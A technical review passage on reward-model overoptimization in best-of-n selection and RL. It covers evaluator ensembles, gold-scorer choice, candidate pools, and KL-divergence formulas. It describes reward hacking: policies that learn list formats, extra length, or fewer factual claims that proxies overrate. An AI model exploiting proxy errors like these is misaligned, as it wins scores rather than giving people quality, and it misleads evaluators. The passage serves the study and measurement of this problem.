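*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't show whether reward models are accurate or share the same error, however many models there are. Suppose five reward models all score the confident wrong answer 2.6. Its true quality could be 2.6, with no error in any model, or 0.6, with every model overrating it by 2. In both cases the scores are identical and the models don't disagree at all. Telling the cases apart takes outside information, such as an answer key or a careful human check.

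### Similar accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much a second scorer's ratings depend on what it shares with the proxy. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

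Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies in a conversation. The third task was to write news summaries consistent with the article, and its reward models learned from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models agreed with the human choice on 71.4% of summary pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For the conversations, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

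Eisenstein and colleagues found differences when they used each model for best-of-n and had the others score its selections. The table gives the average scores for the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Task | Random response | Selected response, scored by the selecting model | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
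| Conversations, n = 32 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

For the summaries, models with different pretraining from the selecting model measured 76% of the gain it had measured, while models with the same pretraining measured 89%. This gap appeared at all three sizes. The two groups differ only in pretraining seed, so models that start from the same pretrained copy must share some errors. A gold scorer with the proxy's own pretraining would therefore detect only about half as much exaggeration as one with different pretraining.

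Even the models with different pretraining shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and all their preference data, so they may also have scored the selected responses too highly.

The models also often chose different responses. Two 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models with the same pretraining.

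In these tests, the average score from the other models kept rising up to the largest n. This is evidence that the selecting model overestimated the improvement, but not that selection made the responses worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues use their finding to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate sets of comparisons. They used one to train a language model and the other to measure the result. The two reward models shared no labels, but their base models were trained on the same pretraining data, so the measured gap between them may understate the problem.

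### The same ensembles under several gold scorers

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models into ensembles of five. In a fine-tune ensemble, all five start from the same pretrained model. In a pretrain ensemble, each starts from a different pretrained model, which makes their errors more varied but takes much more compute.

The first gold scorer was T5-XXL, a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preference data. It matched the human choice on 79.5% of summary pairs and 71.5% of conversation pairs. The table shows how often T5-XXL scored the selected response above one from the base policy. The ensembles use the mean score.

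| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Conversations, n = 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

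The ranking is the same in every row. But T5-XXL was trained on the same human preference data as the models it was scoring, so it might have favoured their mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on this data. They prompted it to compare each selected response with one from the base policy, sampled eight verdicts with the responses in each order, and took the majority.

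The main result was the same under both gold scorers. Under PaLM 2, single models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles significantly outperformed fine-tune ensembles on the summaries, with no significant difference on the conversations. The gap on the conversations was only 1.1 percentage points under T5-XXL, so the two scorers' results differ little there.

Ensembles also do better when the gold scorer is an answer key, though the evidence is thinner. Afrin and Shihab ran best-of-32 on 120 grade-school maths problems, using a small base policy that solved about 3% of problems in a single attempt. Combining five reward models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was detectably better than taking the mean. Eisenstein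 and colleagues likewise found that the mean was usually the best method or close to it.

Together with Coste and colleagues' results, this means ensembles have beaten single proxies under four kinds of gold scorer: a reward model that supplied the proxies' training labels, a reward model trained on the same human labels as the proxies, a prompted judge and an answer key. The advantage was often only a few percentage points, but it is unlikely to be an artefact of one gold scorer.

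The measured decline was less consistent. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained language models against the reward models with reinforcement learning. When they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model (from 0.03 to 0.01) on the summaries, using 770-million-parameter reward models, the T5-XXL score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with the mean of a pretrain ensemble. With pretrain ensembles, T5-XXL scores declined only when the reward models were the smallest size.

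PaLM 2's judgments showed a larger decline in quality than T5-XXL's scores. The researchers concluded that a gold scorer trained on the same preferences as the proxy can overestimate performance. The choice of gold scorer thus affected the apparent damage from heavy optimization more than it affected the ranking of methods.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe their results as less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues. This may be partly because the gold model played a different role in each experiment. When the gold model supplies the labels, the proxies only have to recover its preferences. With human labels, they can also learn the raters' mistakes, which all members of an ensemble may then share. But the two experiments also differed in their models, tasks and training procedures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the gold model's role.

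### Errors that the ensembles kept

After reinforcement learning against pretrain ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that averaging had not removed:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About half of them had a list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length. The longest passage copied from the original post also doubled.
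- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article.

Models trained against the individual members of the ensemble changed in the same directions. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline responses but can all err in the same way on responses far from their training data. When that happens, their disagreement is too low to signal the error.

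Best-of-n would probably produce weaker versions of these changes, because it only selects from the base policy's outputs. But a gold scorer trained on the same preferences may reward the same features and so score these changes as improvements.

Switching to a judge from another company may not help much, because Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges' errors were about as correlated across providers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40).

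Machine translation researchers call the problem "metric interference". They often generate several translations and use an automatic quality measure to select one. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found that this distorts the scores from that measure and from others that correlate with it. Large improvements on the measure used for selection became more likely to coincide with worse scores from other measures and from people. Evaluating with one different measure may therefore not be enough. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one measure for selection and five others for evaluation, and added human ratings for English-to-Japanese translations.

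### A decline that depends on the gold model

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) varied the gold scorer directly. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold scorer with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,280 on 2,733 prompts.

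The gold model in this experiment learned from largely the same labels as the proxies, and it did not label their training data. Its scores were therefore a second estimate of true quality, although the experiment treated them as true quality itself.

For each pair of proxy and gold model, Wen and colleagues compared how much the gold score rose when selecting with the proxy and when selecting with the gold model. Proxies that agreed with the gold model on more test pairs generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but results could still differ considerably between proxies with similar accuracy.

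They also worked out what to expect if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Accuracy would then fix the share of the proxy's gain that the gold model confirms. Wen and colleagues calculated this numerically, but there is also a simple formula. With a as the accuracy and angles in radians, the share is

sin²(π × (a − 0.5))

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, as in the earlier example with equal variances, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% is real. Some of the actual pairs clearly did not follow this relationship, so accuracy did not determine how much a proxy would overoptimize.

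Changing the gold model made the most striking difference. Gold scores hardly fell as selection became stronger when the gold model was trained on the unflipped labels, but they fell noticeably for nearly all proxies when it was trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped. Eight of the nine proxies are the same in both cases, so the choice of gold model must account for most of the change.

The noisier gold model must have given systematically lower scores to the kinds of responses that the proxies ranked at the very top. Random errors in the gold scores would not explain the fall, because they would largely average out over 2,733 prompts. Nor did the fall occur simply because the noisier gold model had learned from labels less like the proxies'. Wen and colleagues arranged the flips so that two models with 15% and 20% of their labels flipped, for example, disagreed on only 5% of labels.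 Any proxy with more than 7.5% of its labels flipped had therefore learned from labels closer to the noisier gold model's than to the clean one's.

The gold model trained on clean labels probably reflects what people want better than the noisier one does, and it showed almost no decline. An experimenter with only the noisier model might have reported serious overoptimization. But the clean model could also be wrong, for instance by sharing an error with the proxies, and the experiment included no human ratings of the selected responses to show which gold model was right.

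Wen and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts its results under a different kind of gold scorer. They used publicly available reward models for best-of-32 and had GPT-4o judge the selected responses. More accurate reward models again tended to do better, but those with similar accuracy got noticeably different results.

### How a ranking could reverse

The earlier 5% example shows what it would take for the gold scorer to change the winner. True quality equals the proxy percentile up to 0.95 and is 0 above that. Consider a robust method that discards every response from the worthless top 5% and returns the highest-scoring one that remains. For n = 4 or more, its average quality is almost exactly

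0.95 − 1/(n + 1)

Suppose the gold scorer is right about every response outside the top 5% but gives those inside it a score of 0.8 or 1 instead of 0. This changes the scores of plain best-of-n but not those of the robust method, which almost never returns a response from the top 5%.

| n | Robust method, under any of the three scorers | Plain best-of-n, true quality | Plain best-of-n, worthless responses scored 0.8 | Plain best-of-n, worthless responses scored 1 |
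|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Very large | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With a score of 0.8, the measured curve for plain best-of-n peaks near 0.84 at about n = 14 and then falls only to 0.80. The robust method still scores higher at large n, but its measured advantage at n = 32 is 0.10, while the true advantage is 0.74. At n = 4, plain best-of-n already scores slightly higher.

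With a score of 1, the decline disappears and the ranking reverses at every n in the table. For very large n, plain best-of-n gets 1.00 and the robust method gets 0.95, although their true qualities are 0 and 0.95. The experimenter would conclude that the robust method is needlessly cautious.

When n is small, a smaller error in the gold scorer is enough to reverse the result. At n = 4, plain best-of-n wins if the worthless responses get a gold score above about 0.71, because the best alternative in such a small batch is often mediocre. The score has to exceed 0.89 at n = 16 and 0.95 for very large n.

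A lenient gold scorer doesn't change the winner as long as it is equally lenient towards both methods. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the general result for a judge that marks outputs as good or bad. Suppose 50% of answers from plain best-of-n are good, compared with 60% from a robust method. If the judge approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones from either method, the approval rates are 55% and 62%. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to 7, but the robust method still ranks first. If the judge instead approves half of the bad answers from plain best-of-n, that method appears to win with an approval rate of 70%.

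A particular risk when comparing selection methods is that the gold scorer will be more lenient toward one than another. If it shares the proxy's errors, it will approve more of the bad answers from plain best-of-n, because plain best-of-n selects answers that the proxy overrates.

### Has anyone observed a reversal?

No published comparison of best-of-n selection methods appears to show that shared errors make plain best-of-n score higher under one gold scorer and the robust method score higher under another. The closest examples come from related problems.

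*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which studies judges of successive versions of coding agents, cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that rankings can reverse when a judge's bias depends on the model it is judging. It also cites an experiment by Bodhwani and colleagues (2026) in which judges deciding which of two agents to release favoured the one with the lower reward when the two were close. The reversal in that experiment was between agents, not between ways of selecting a response.

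Afrin and Shihab came close to meeting the necessary conditions for best-of-n. They compared two gold scorers from different model families, neither of which was used to select responses. The rank correlation between the two was 0.42 on grade-school maths problems. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so responses that one scorer rated higher tended to get lower ratings from the other. At least one of them must have been a poor guide to quality on those prompts. The measured loss from imperfect selection depended on which scorer they used, but they do not report that the order of selection methods changed.

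*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) tested a robust reinforcement learning method in both of the designs described above. In the first, a 13-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training data for a 7-billion-parameter proxy. The gold score fell under ordinary training but not under the robust method. In the second, the proxy learned from human preferences, and GPT-4 and human labellers judged the results together. On assistant conversations, the robust method won 31% of comparisons and lost 20%, with the rest tied. On Reddit summaries, it won 75% and lost 18%. The robust method did better in both designs, but the proxies differed as well as the gold scorers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gold scorer.

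Few experiments score the same selected responses with more than one gold scorer, so the lack of a published reversal is only weak evidence that reversals are rare. Eisenstein and colleagues used more than one, but only up to n = 64, and they found no sign that best-of-n had begun to reduce quality. If few of the selected responses were badly overrated, even a gold scorer that shared the proxy's errors would have been unlikely to change the ranking.

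## Does the pool of candidate responses change the result?

The pool of candidate responses can change where true quality peaks, and a pool that is too small can hide the decline completely, because best-of-n can only select mistakes that the base policy has already generated. There is less evidence on whether the pool changes which selection method performs better. Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with plain best-of-n. With the stronger proxies, the better method varied between tasks and base policies, but many of the differences were within statistical error.

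### One pool, every value of n

The direct way to measure best-of-16 is to generate 16 responses to each prompt and record the gold score of the one with the highest proxy score. Measuring best-of-32 this way takes 32 new responses per prompt. Coste and colleagues call this method "very wasteful". Like Gao and colleagues, they instead used an estimator from the WebGPT project, which takes N stored responses per prompt and averages that gold score over every possible batch of n, for any n up to N.

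The first step is to sort the responses from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The response of rank i wins a batch if the batch contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. With C(a, b) as the number of ways to choose b items from a, this happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible batches. The response therefore has weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

and the estimate is the weighted sum of the gold scores. The table applies this to the four responses to the antibiotics prompt, with invented gold scores.

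| Response | Proxy score | Gold score | Weight at n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled answer | 0.3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short correct answer | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuller explanation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Confident wrong answer | 2.6 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated gold score** | | | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0 |

At n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The wrong answer wins the three pairs that include it, the fuller explanation wins two, and the short answer wins only against the muddled one. Four responses are enough to draw a curve, and this one peaks at n = 2.

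The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many pools. Any n responses chosen from the pool without regard to their scores are n independent draws from the base policy, so each batch is equivalent to running best-of-n once. Overlap between batches affects only the precision of their average.

Gao and colleagues contrast this with drawing batches from the pool at random with replacement, so the same response can enter a batch more than once. When a batch drawn this way is as large as the pool (n = N), it misses the pool's top response about 37% of the time, so it behaves like a smaller batch.

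### How much evidence is behind each point

The top-scoring response in a pool of N has weight n/N, so the estimate depends on fewer responses as n approaches N. The table shows this for a pool of 12,600. The last column gives the number of equally weighted responses that would average out random variation equally well.

| n | Weight of the top-scoring response | Effective number of responses per prompt |
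|---|---|---|
| 126 | 1% | 199 |
| 1,260 | 10% | 19 |
| 6,300 | 50% | 3 |
| 12,500 | 99% | 1 |

At n = N, the estimate uses one response per prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the last point on the curve is an average of 1,000 gold scores, even though the pool contains 12.6 million responses.

Storing more responses than the largest n on the chart reduces the standard error. Suppose 100 prompts all behave like the earlier 5% example, in which the top-scoring 5% of responses are worthless. With 16 responses per prompt, the standard error at n = 16 is about 0.04, nearly a fifth of the true fall from the peak. With 160 per prompt, it is about 0.01.

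Neighbouring points on the curve are also correlated, because they depend on many of the same responses. If a batch doubles in size, its old winner still wins half the time. In Gao and colleagues' riddle example, the six values of n from 100 to 30,000 involve only three different responses.

A smooth curve does not show that the estimate is precise. The estimate changes gradually with n because the weights do, even if its value at large n depends on a few atypical responses. Neighboring points also put similar weights on the same responses, so a formula's close fit to a hundred points from one pool is not equivalent to a hundred independent tests.

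Error bars should come from resampling prompts, since prompts are the independent units. The experimenter draws 1,000 prompts at random with replacement from the original 1,000, keeps each prompt's whole pool, and recalculates the average curve. Repeating this many times shows how much the curve varies, and the peaks of the new curves give a range for the peak n. To compare two selection methods, the experimenter calculates both curves from the same resampled prompts and takes the difference, so that prompts that are hard for both methods add less noise.

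Treating the 12.6 million responses as independent observations would make the error bars far too narrow. Resampling prompts leaves the proxy fixed, so it can't measure variation between proxies. That requires training several proxies, as Coste and colleagues did with five random seeds and Khalaf and colleagues did with four.

### The shared Pythia pool

Coste and colleagues released a pool with 12,600 responses from the Pythia base policy to each of 1,000 prompts in *AlpacaFarm*'s validation set, together with their gold scores, and Khalaf and colleagues reused it. Agreement between the two experiments is good evidence that a result does not depend on one team's proxies or code, but not that it holds for another base policy, set of prompts or gold scorer. Because the experiments share responses and gold scores, both will miss a kind of persuasive mistake if the Pythia model rarely writes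 it or the gold model overrates it.

Disagreement on a shared pool can be more informative, because it rules out several explanations. Khalaf and colleagues saw immediate falls in gold score, and Coste and colleagues did not. The responses and their gold scores were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the proxies, and the pool alone evidently does not determine the peak n.

Khalaf and colleagues also took their training comparisons from the released pool. A proxy trained on 80,000 comparisons, spread over 1,000 prompts, would have been trained on up to 160 responses per prompt, or 1.3% of the pool. If those prompts included some of the 800 test prompts, the test partly reused training material. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem by training their proxies on separate instructions.

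### What can move the peak

The 5% example shows why the base policy should matter. If a share p of responses is worthless, and true quality otherwise still equals the proxy percentile, true quality peaks at an n of roughly 1/√p. The peak is at 2 when 20% of responses are worthless, 4 at 5%, 9 or 10 at 1%, and 31 at 0.1%. A change in how often the base policy writes responses that the proxy overrates can therefore move the peak, even if the proxy stays the same.

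Gao and colleagues compared base policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model started with better responses and gained less from selection. The gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which for best-of-n means almost the same n, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to overoptimize sooner. With reinforcement learning, the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both models.

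In the 5% example, this would happen if the larger model wrote better responses overall but wrote overrated ones about as often as the smaller one. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger model may simply imitate the human demonstrations more accurately. The result is reassuring for comparisons between models of the same family with the same fine-tuning. But they tested only two sizes and warn that they may have missed trends. The result also doesn't cover changes in model family or training data.

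**Temperature and truncation.** Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At 1.0, the model samples words according to its own probabilities, and at lower values it picks the most likely words more often. Truncation excludes unlikely words altogether. For example, top-p truncation at 0.9 limits each choice to the smallest set of words (strictly, tokens) whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

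Even light truncation can exclude most of the responses a model would otherwise write. If it removes 5% of the probability at each word of a 100-word response, only 0.6% of those responses could still appear in the pool. Truncation should delay the decline in true quality if proxies mostly overrate strange responses, but it could also remove unusual good answers.

Coste and colleagues generated their responses at a temperature of 1.0 with top-p at 0.9. For reinforcement learning they set top-p to 1.0 (no truncation), so their two optimization methods started from slightly different distributions. Khalaf and colleagues also used a temperature of 1.0 for their pool of 60,000 summaries, but sampled from only the 50 most likely words at each step. None of these experiments appears to have varied the settings while keeping the proxy fixed, so the size of their effect is unknown.

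**Duplicates.** On prompts with short answers, the base policy may write the same response many times. Deleting the copies changes the distribution that the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose a pool of 100 responses contains 96 copies of the correct answer and four different wrong answers, all of which the proxy scores higher than the correct one. A batch of two contains a wrong answer 8% of the time, so best-of-2 is 92% accurate. Without the copies, the pool has one correct answer and four wrong ones, so every pair contains a wrong answer and the measured accuracy is zero.

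Duplicate responses do not harm the estimator, because identical responses have identical scores. But they make n overstate how many different responses were available for selection, so it is useful to know how many distinct responses a pool contains for each prompt.

The mix of prompts can change the result, because a curve averaged over prompts can peak where no individual prompt's curve does. Suppose the top-scoring 20% of responses are worthless on half the prompts, and no responses are worthless on the other half. Quality peaks at n = 2 in the first group and never falls in the second, but the average peaks at n = 4. If only a tenth of the prompts are in the first group, the average keeps rising towards 0.90, even though quality on those prompts falls to zero. An experimenter could therefore remove the decline from the average by adding easier prompts. Gui and colleagues found failures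 in the tail only in code generation, which suggests that real tasks can differ in this way.

Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues trained their proxies on pairs of responses from the same base policy that they later used for best-of-n, so only the extreme responses in the pool were unlike the training data. Huang and colleagues used existing reward models, so even ordinary responses from the base policy might have been unlike the data those models were trained on.

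Training the proxy on responses from a different model than the one that generates the candidates could make the decline start earlier, but the evidence is mixed. The weakest reward models tested overoptimized, while the strongest usually didn't need protection against overoptimization. The models also differed in size and quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. A direct test would train two proxies on the same number of comparisons, one using responses from the base policy and the other using responses from a different model, and have both score the same pool of candidates.

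### Does another pool change the ranking?

The closest evidence concerns the ranking of proxies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 with 14 publicly available reward models. They used 500 competition-style maths problems and two base policies, a 7-billion-parameter maths specialist and an 8-billion-parameter general-purpose Llama model. One of their gold scorers was an answer key.

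They fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the proxy and gold scores and summarized each reward model by a single number:

γ = (area between the proxy and gold curves) / (area under the gold curve)

A lower γ means that the gold score keeps up better with the proxy score. γ does not directly measure a decline, since it is also high when the gold score rises slowly without ever falling.

The two base policies gave similar rankings of the reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (calculated from the published values of γ), but some positions changed. With the maths specialist, Skywork's reward model was best, with a γ of 0.42 against 0.46 for Qwen's. With the Llama model, Qwen's was ahead, with a γ of 0.35 against 0.44 for Skywork's. Another reward model dropped from fifth place to ninth.

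This suggests that changing the base policy rarely reverses large differences but can reverse small ones. The reward models differed greatly in quality, and with the maths specialist, best-of-64 accuracy ranged from 26% for the worst to 56% for the best. Selection methods often differ by only a few percentage points, so their ranking may well be less stable. Both pools used the same problems, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of changing the mix of prompts.

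Kim and colleagues found that the choice of responses matters much more in the short tests that researchers often use to evaluate reward models. These tests check whether a reward model scores a correct solution above one or more wrong ones. The table shows how well different versions of the test predicted γ with the maths specialist as base policy, where r² ranges from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction).

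| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | One, from GPT-4 without training on human feedback | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Gemma 2 | 0.50 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Qwen 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |

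The reward models and their values of γ are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the test responses. Part of the problem in the first row is that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate right from wrong by length, without checking the maths. Wrong answers from one model gave less reliable results than a mixture from several models, presumably because each model makes only some of the possible mistakes.

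A best-of-n pool normally comes from one model. That is appropriate for predicting how a selection method will perform with that model, but it is a narrow basis for claiming that the method is robust in general.

### Coverage

Huang and colleagues use coverage to describe how readily the base policy produces good responses. They compare the base policy with a hypothetical better policy that an experimenter would like to match. They divide a response's probability under the better policy by its probability under the base policy. The coverage coefficient is the average of this ratio over the better policy's responses.

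Suppose the better policy always gives a good explanation about antibiotics, and the base policy does so 10% of the time. If both policies word their good explanations the same way, the coefficient is 10. If the base policy gives a good explanation only 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100. A lower coefficient is better because best-of-n needs a batch at least about as large as the coefficient to have a reasonable chance of finding what the better policy would have written.

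Poor coverage limits every selection rule that works by sampling from the base policy and scoring the results. If ε is again the proxy's root-mean-square error and C is the coefficient, there are cases where any such rule falls short of the better policy by at least

¼ × ε × √C

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, this loss is 0.125. In the worst case, no change to the selection rule can remove it, so removing it requires a better proxy or a better base policy.

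Plain best-of-n can do badly with large batches even when coverage is good. Huang and colleagues prove that, even with a small coverage coefficient, there are cases where best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at least ε√n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of responses therefore doubles this lower bound on the loss. The bound describes the worst case for a given average error, and many proxies with the same average error would do less harm.

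The coefficient describes access to good responses but doesn't measure how often the base policy writes overrated ones. Two base policies might both write a good explanation 10% of the time, while one writes the confident wrong answer in 5% of its responses and the other in 0.1%. They would have the same coverage of good explanations, but plain best-of-n would start to fail at a much smaller n with the first. To predict where true quality peaks, an experimenter would need to know both the coverage and the frequency of overrated responses.

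### When the pool is too small

The cases in Huang and colleagues' proof involve overrated responses that the base policy produces so rarely that they appear only when n is large. An experiment with a small pool of responses will usually miss them.

Suppose true quality equals the proxy percentile, except that the 0.001% of responses with the highest proxy scores are worthless. The table compares plain best-of-n with an ideal filter that discards every worthless response and returns the best of the rest.

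| n | Batches with a worthless response | Plain best-of-n | Ideal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06% | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| 512 | 0.5% | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 12,500 | 12% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 1.00 |

An experiment that stopped at n = 512 would find no meaningful difference between the two methods. Both would look safe, although one fails badly at large n. A more accurate gold scorer would hardly help, because nearly all the selected responses are good.

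A small pool also puts cautious methods at a disadvantage. In this example, InferenceTimePessimism with its threshold at the 50th percentile would average about 0.83 at both n = 512 and n = 100,000. At n = 512 it would lose clearly to plain best-of-n, and the experimenter might conclude that its caution was pointless. At n = 100,000 it would win by a wide margin. The experiment measures the quality lost through caution at every n, but it can measure the benefit only if the pool contains the kind of response that caution guards against.

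Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of ensembles stopped at n = 64 without finding a decline. If the base policy produced a badly overrated response once in every 1,000 attempts, 94% of batches of 64 would not contain one. Their result is good evidence about small batches, where the ensembles made selection more accurate, but little evidence of how the ensembles would handle rare errors at n = 10,000.

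No pool is large enough to rule out every rare fault, but a small one can contain evidence of a fault that is hard to see in the average curve. In the example, 1,000 prompts with 512 responses each would include about five worthless responses. These would lower the average gold score at n = 512 by only about 0.005, which an experimenter could easily mistake for noise. Reading the top-ranked responses with the lowest gold scores would probably reveal the worthless ones, unless the gold scorer had overrated them too.

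## Does plotting against KL divergence change which method looks best?

Plotting against KL divergence can change which method looks best, but only for some methods. Ensembles and caution always return the response with the highest value of some score, and for such rules n determines the KL divergence. Soft best-of-n, InferenceTimePessimism and other rules that sometimes pass over the top response stay closer to the base policy at the same n. Such a rule can beat plain best-of-n when both draw 16 responses but lose to it when both are compared at the same KL divergence.

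### From percentiles to nats

KL divergence measures how much a selection rule's distribution over responses differs from the base policy's. The calculation divides each response's probability under the rule by its probability under the base policy, then averages the natural logarithm of this ratio over the responses that the rule returns. A rule that picks at random has a KL divergence of 0.

For best-of-n, the calculation needs only the percentile u of the selected response's proxy score. A random response has density 1 at every percentile, and the selected response has density n·u^(n−1), as in the worked example at the start. The ratio of the two is n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of

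log n + (n − 1) log u

The chance that the highest of n percentiles is below u is u^n, which makes u^n itself uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a uniform number averages −1, so log u averages −1/n. This gives

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. OpenAI notes that log n is a natural guess, because best-of-n roughly picks from the top 1/n of responses. The exact value is lower by almost 1 because the best of n often falls outside the top 1/n.

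### When the formula is too high

The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025). Researchers had long treated it as exact. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

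The same happens whenever the top-scoring response is common. If the base policy produces it 10% of the time, selection can make it at most ten times as likely, so the KL divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. The table compares the formula with the true value in this case, assuming that each of the other responses is very rare.

| n | Formula | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
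| 16 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 |

The formula is accurate as long as a batch is unlikely to contain the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. Long, open-ended answers rarely repeat, but short factual ones may. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already clearly too high at n = 20 with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. That test scored each response by its own likelihood, which favours common responses and so makes the error larger.

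As a correction, the researchers propose an estimator that uses the base policy's probability ε for the selected response:

(1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log{[1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε}

If ε is the probability of the top-scoring response and all the others are rare, this expression is exact, and it gives the values in the right-hand column of the table. Experimenters don't know which possible response would score highest, so they calculate the expression for each response that best-of-n selects and average the results. The estimate never exceeds the original formula. The researchers conjecture that on average it doesn't underestimate the true value. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but the researchers haven't proved it. The estimates can vary a lot when a rare top response appears in some batches and not in others.

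Ties between scores also make the formula overestimate the KL divergence, even if every response is unique. Suppose the proxy records only whether a program passes its tests, and 10% of responses pass. Once a batch contains a passing response, best-of-n picks at random among those that pass, so the KL divergence again can't exceed 2.3 nats. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that the formula remains an upper bound when scores are tied. For the formula to be exact, he requires infinitely many possible responses, a different score for each, and scores that vary continuously.

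Beirami and colleagues call published curves that use the formula conservative, because best-of-n achieved its gains with less KL divergence than the charts show. This is reassuring when a score keeps rising. But when true quality peaks and then falls, the same error shifts the peak to the right, so the decline appears to start at a higher KL divergence than it did.

### Rules that the formula only relabels

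An ensemble's mean score and its minimum score may select different responses from the same batch. Each rule picks the response that ranks highest on its own score, and that response's percentile u on that score has density n·u^(n−1). The two rules therefore have the same KL divergence at the same n if duplicates and ties are rare. The same is true of the variance penalty and of caution.

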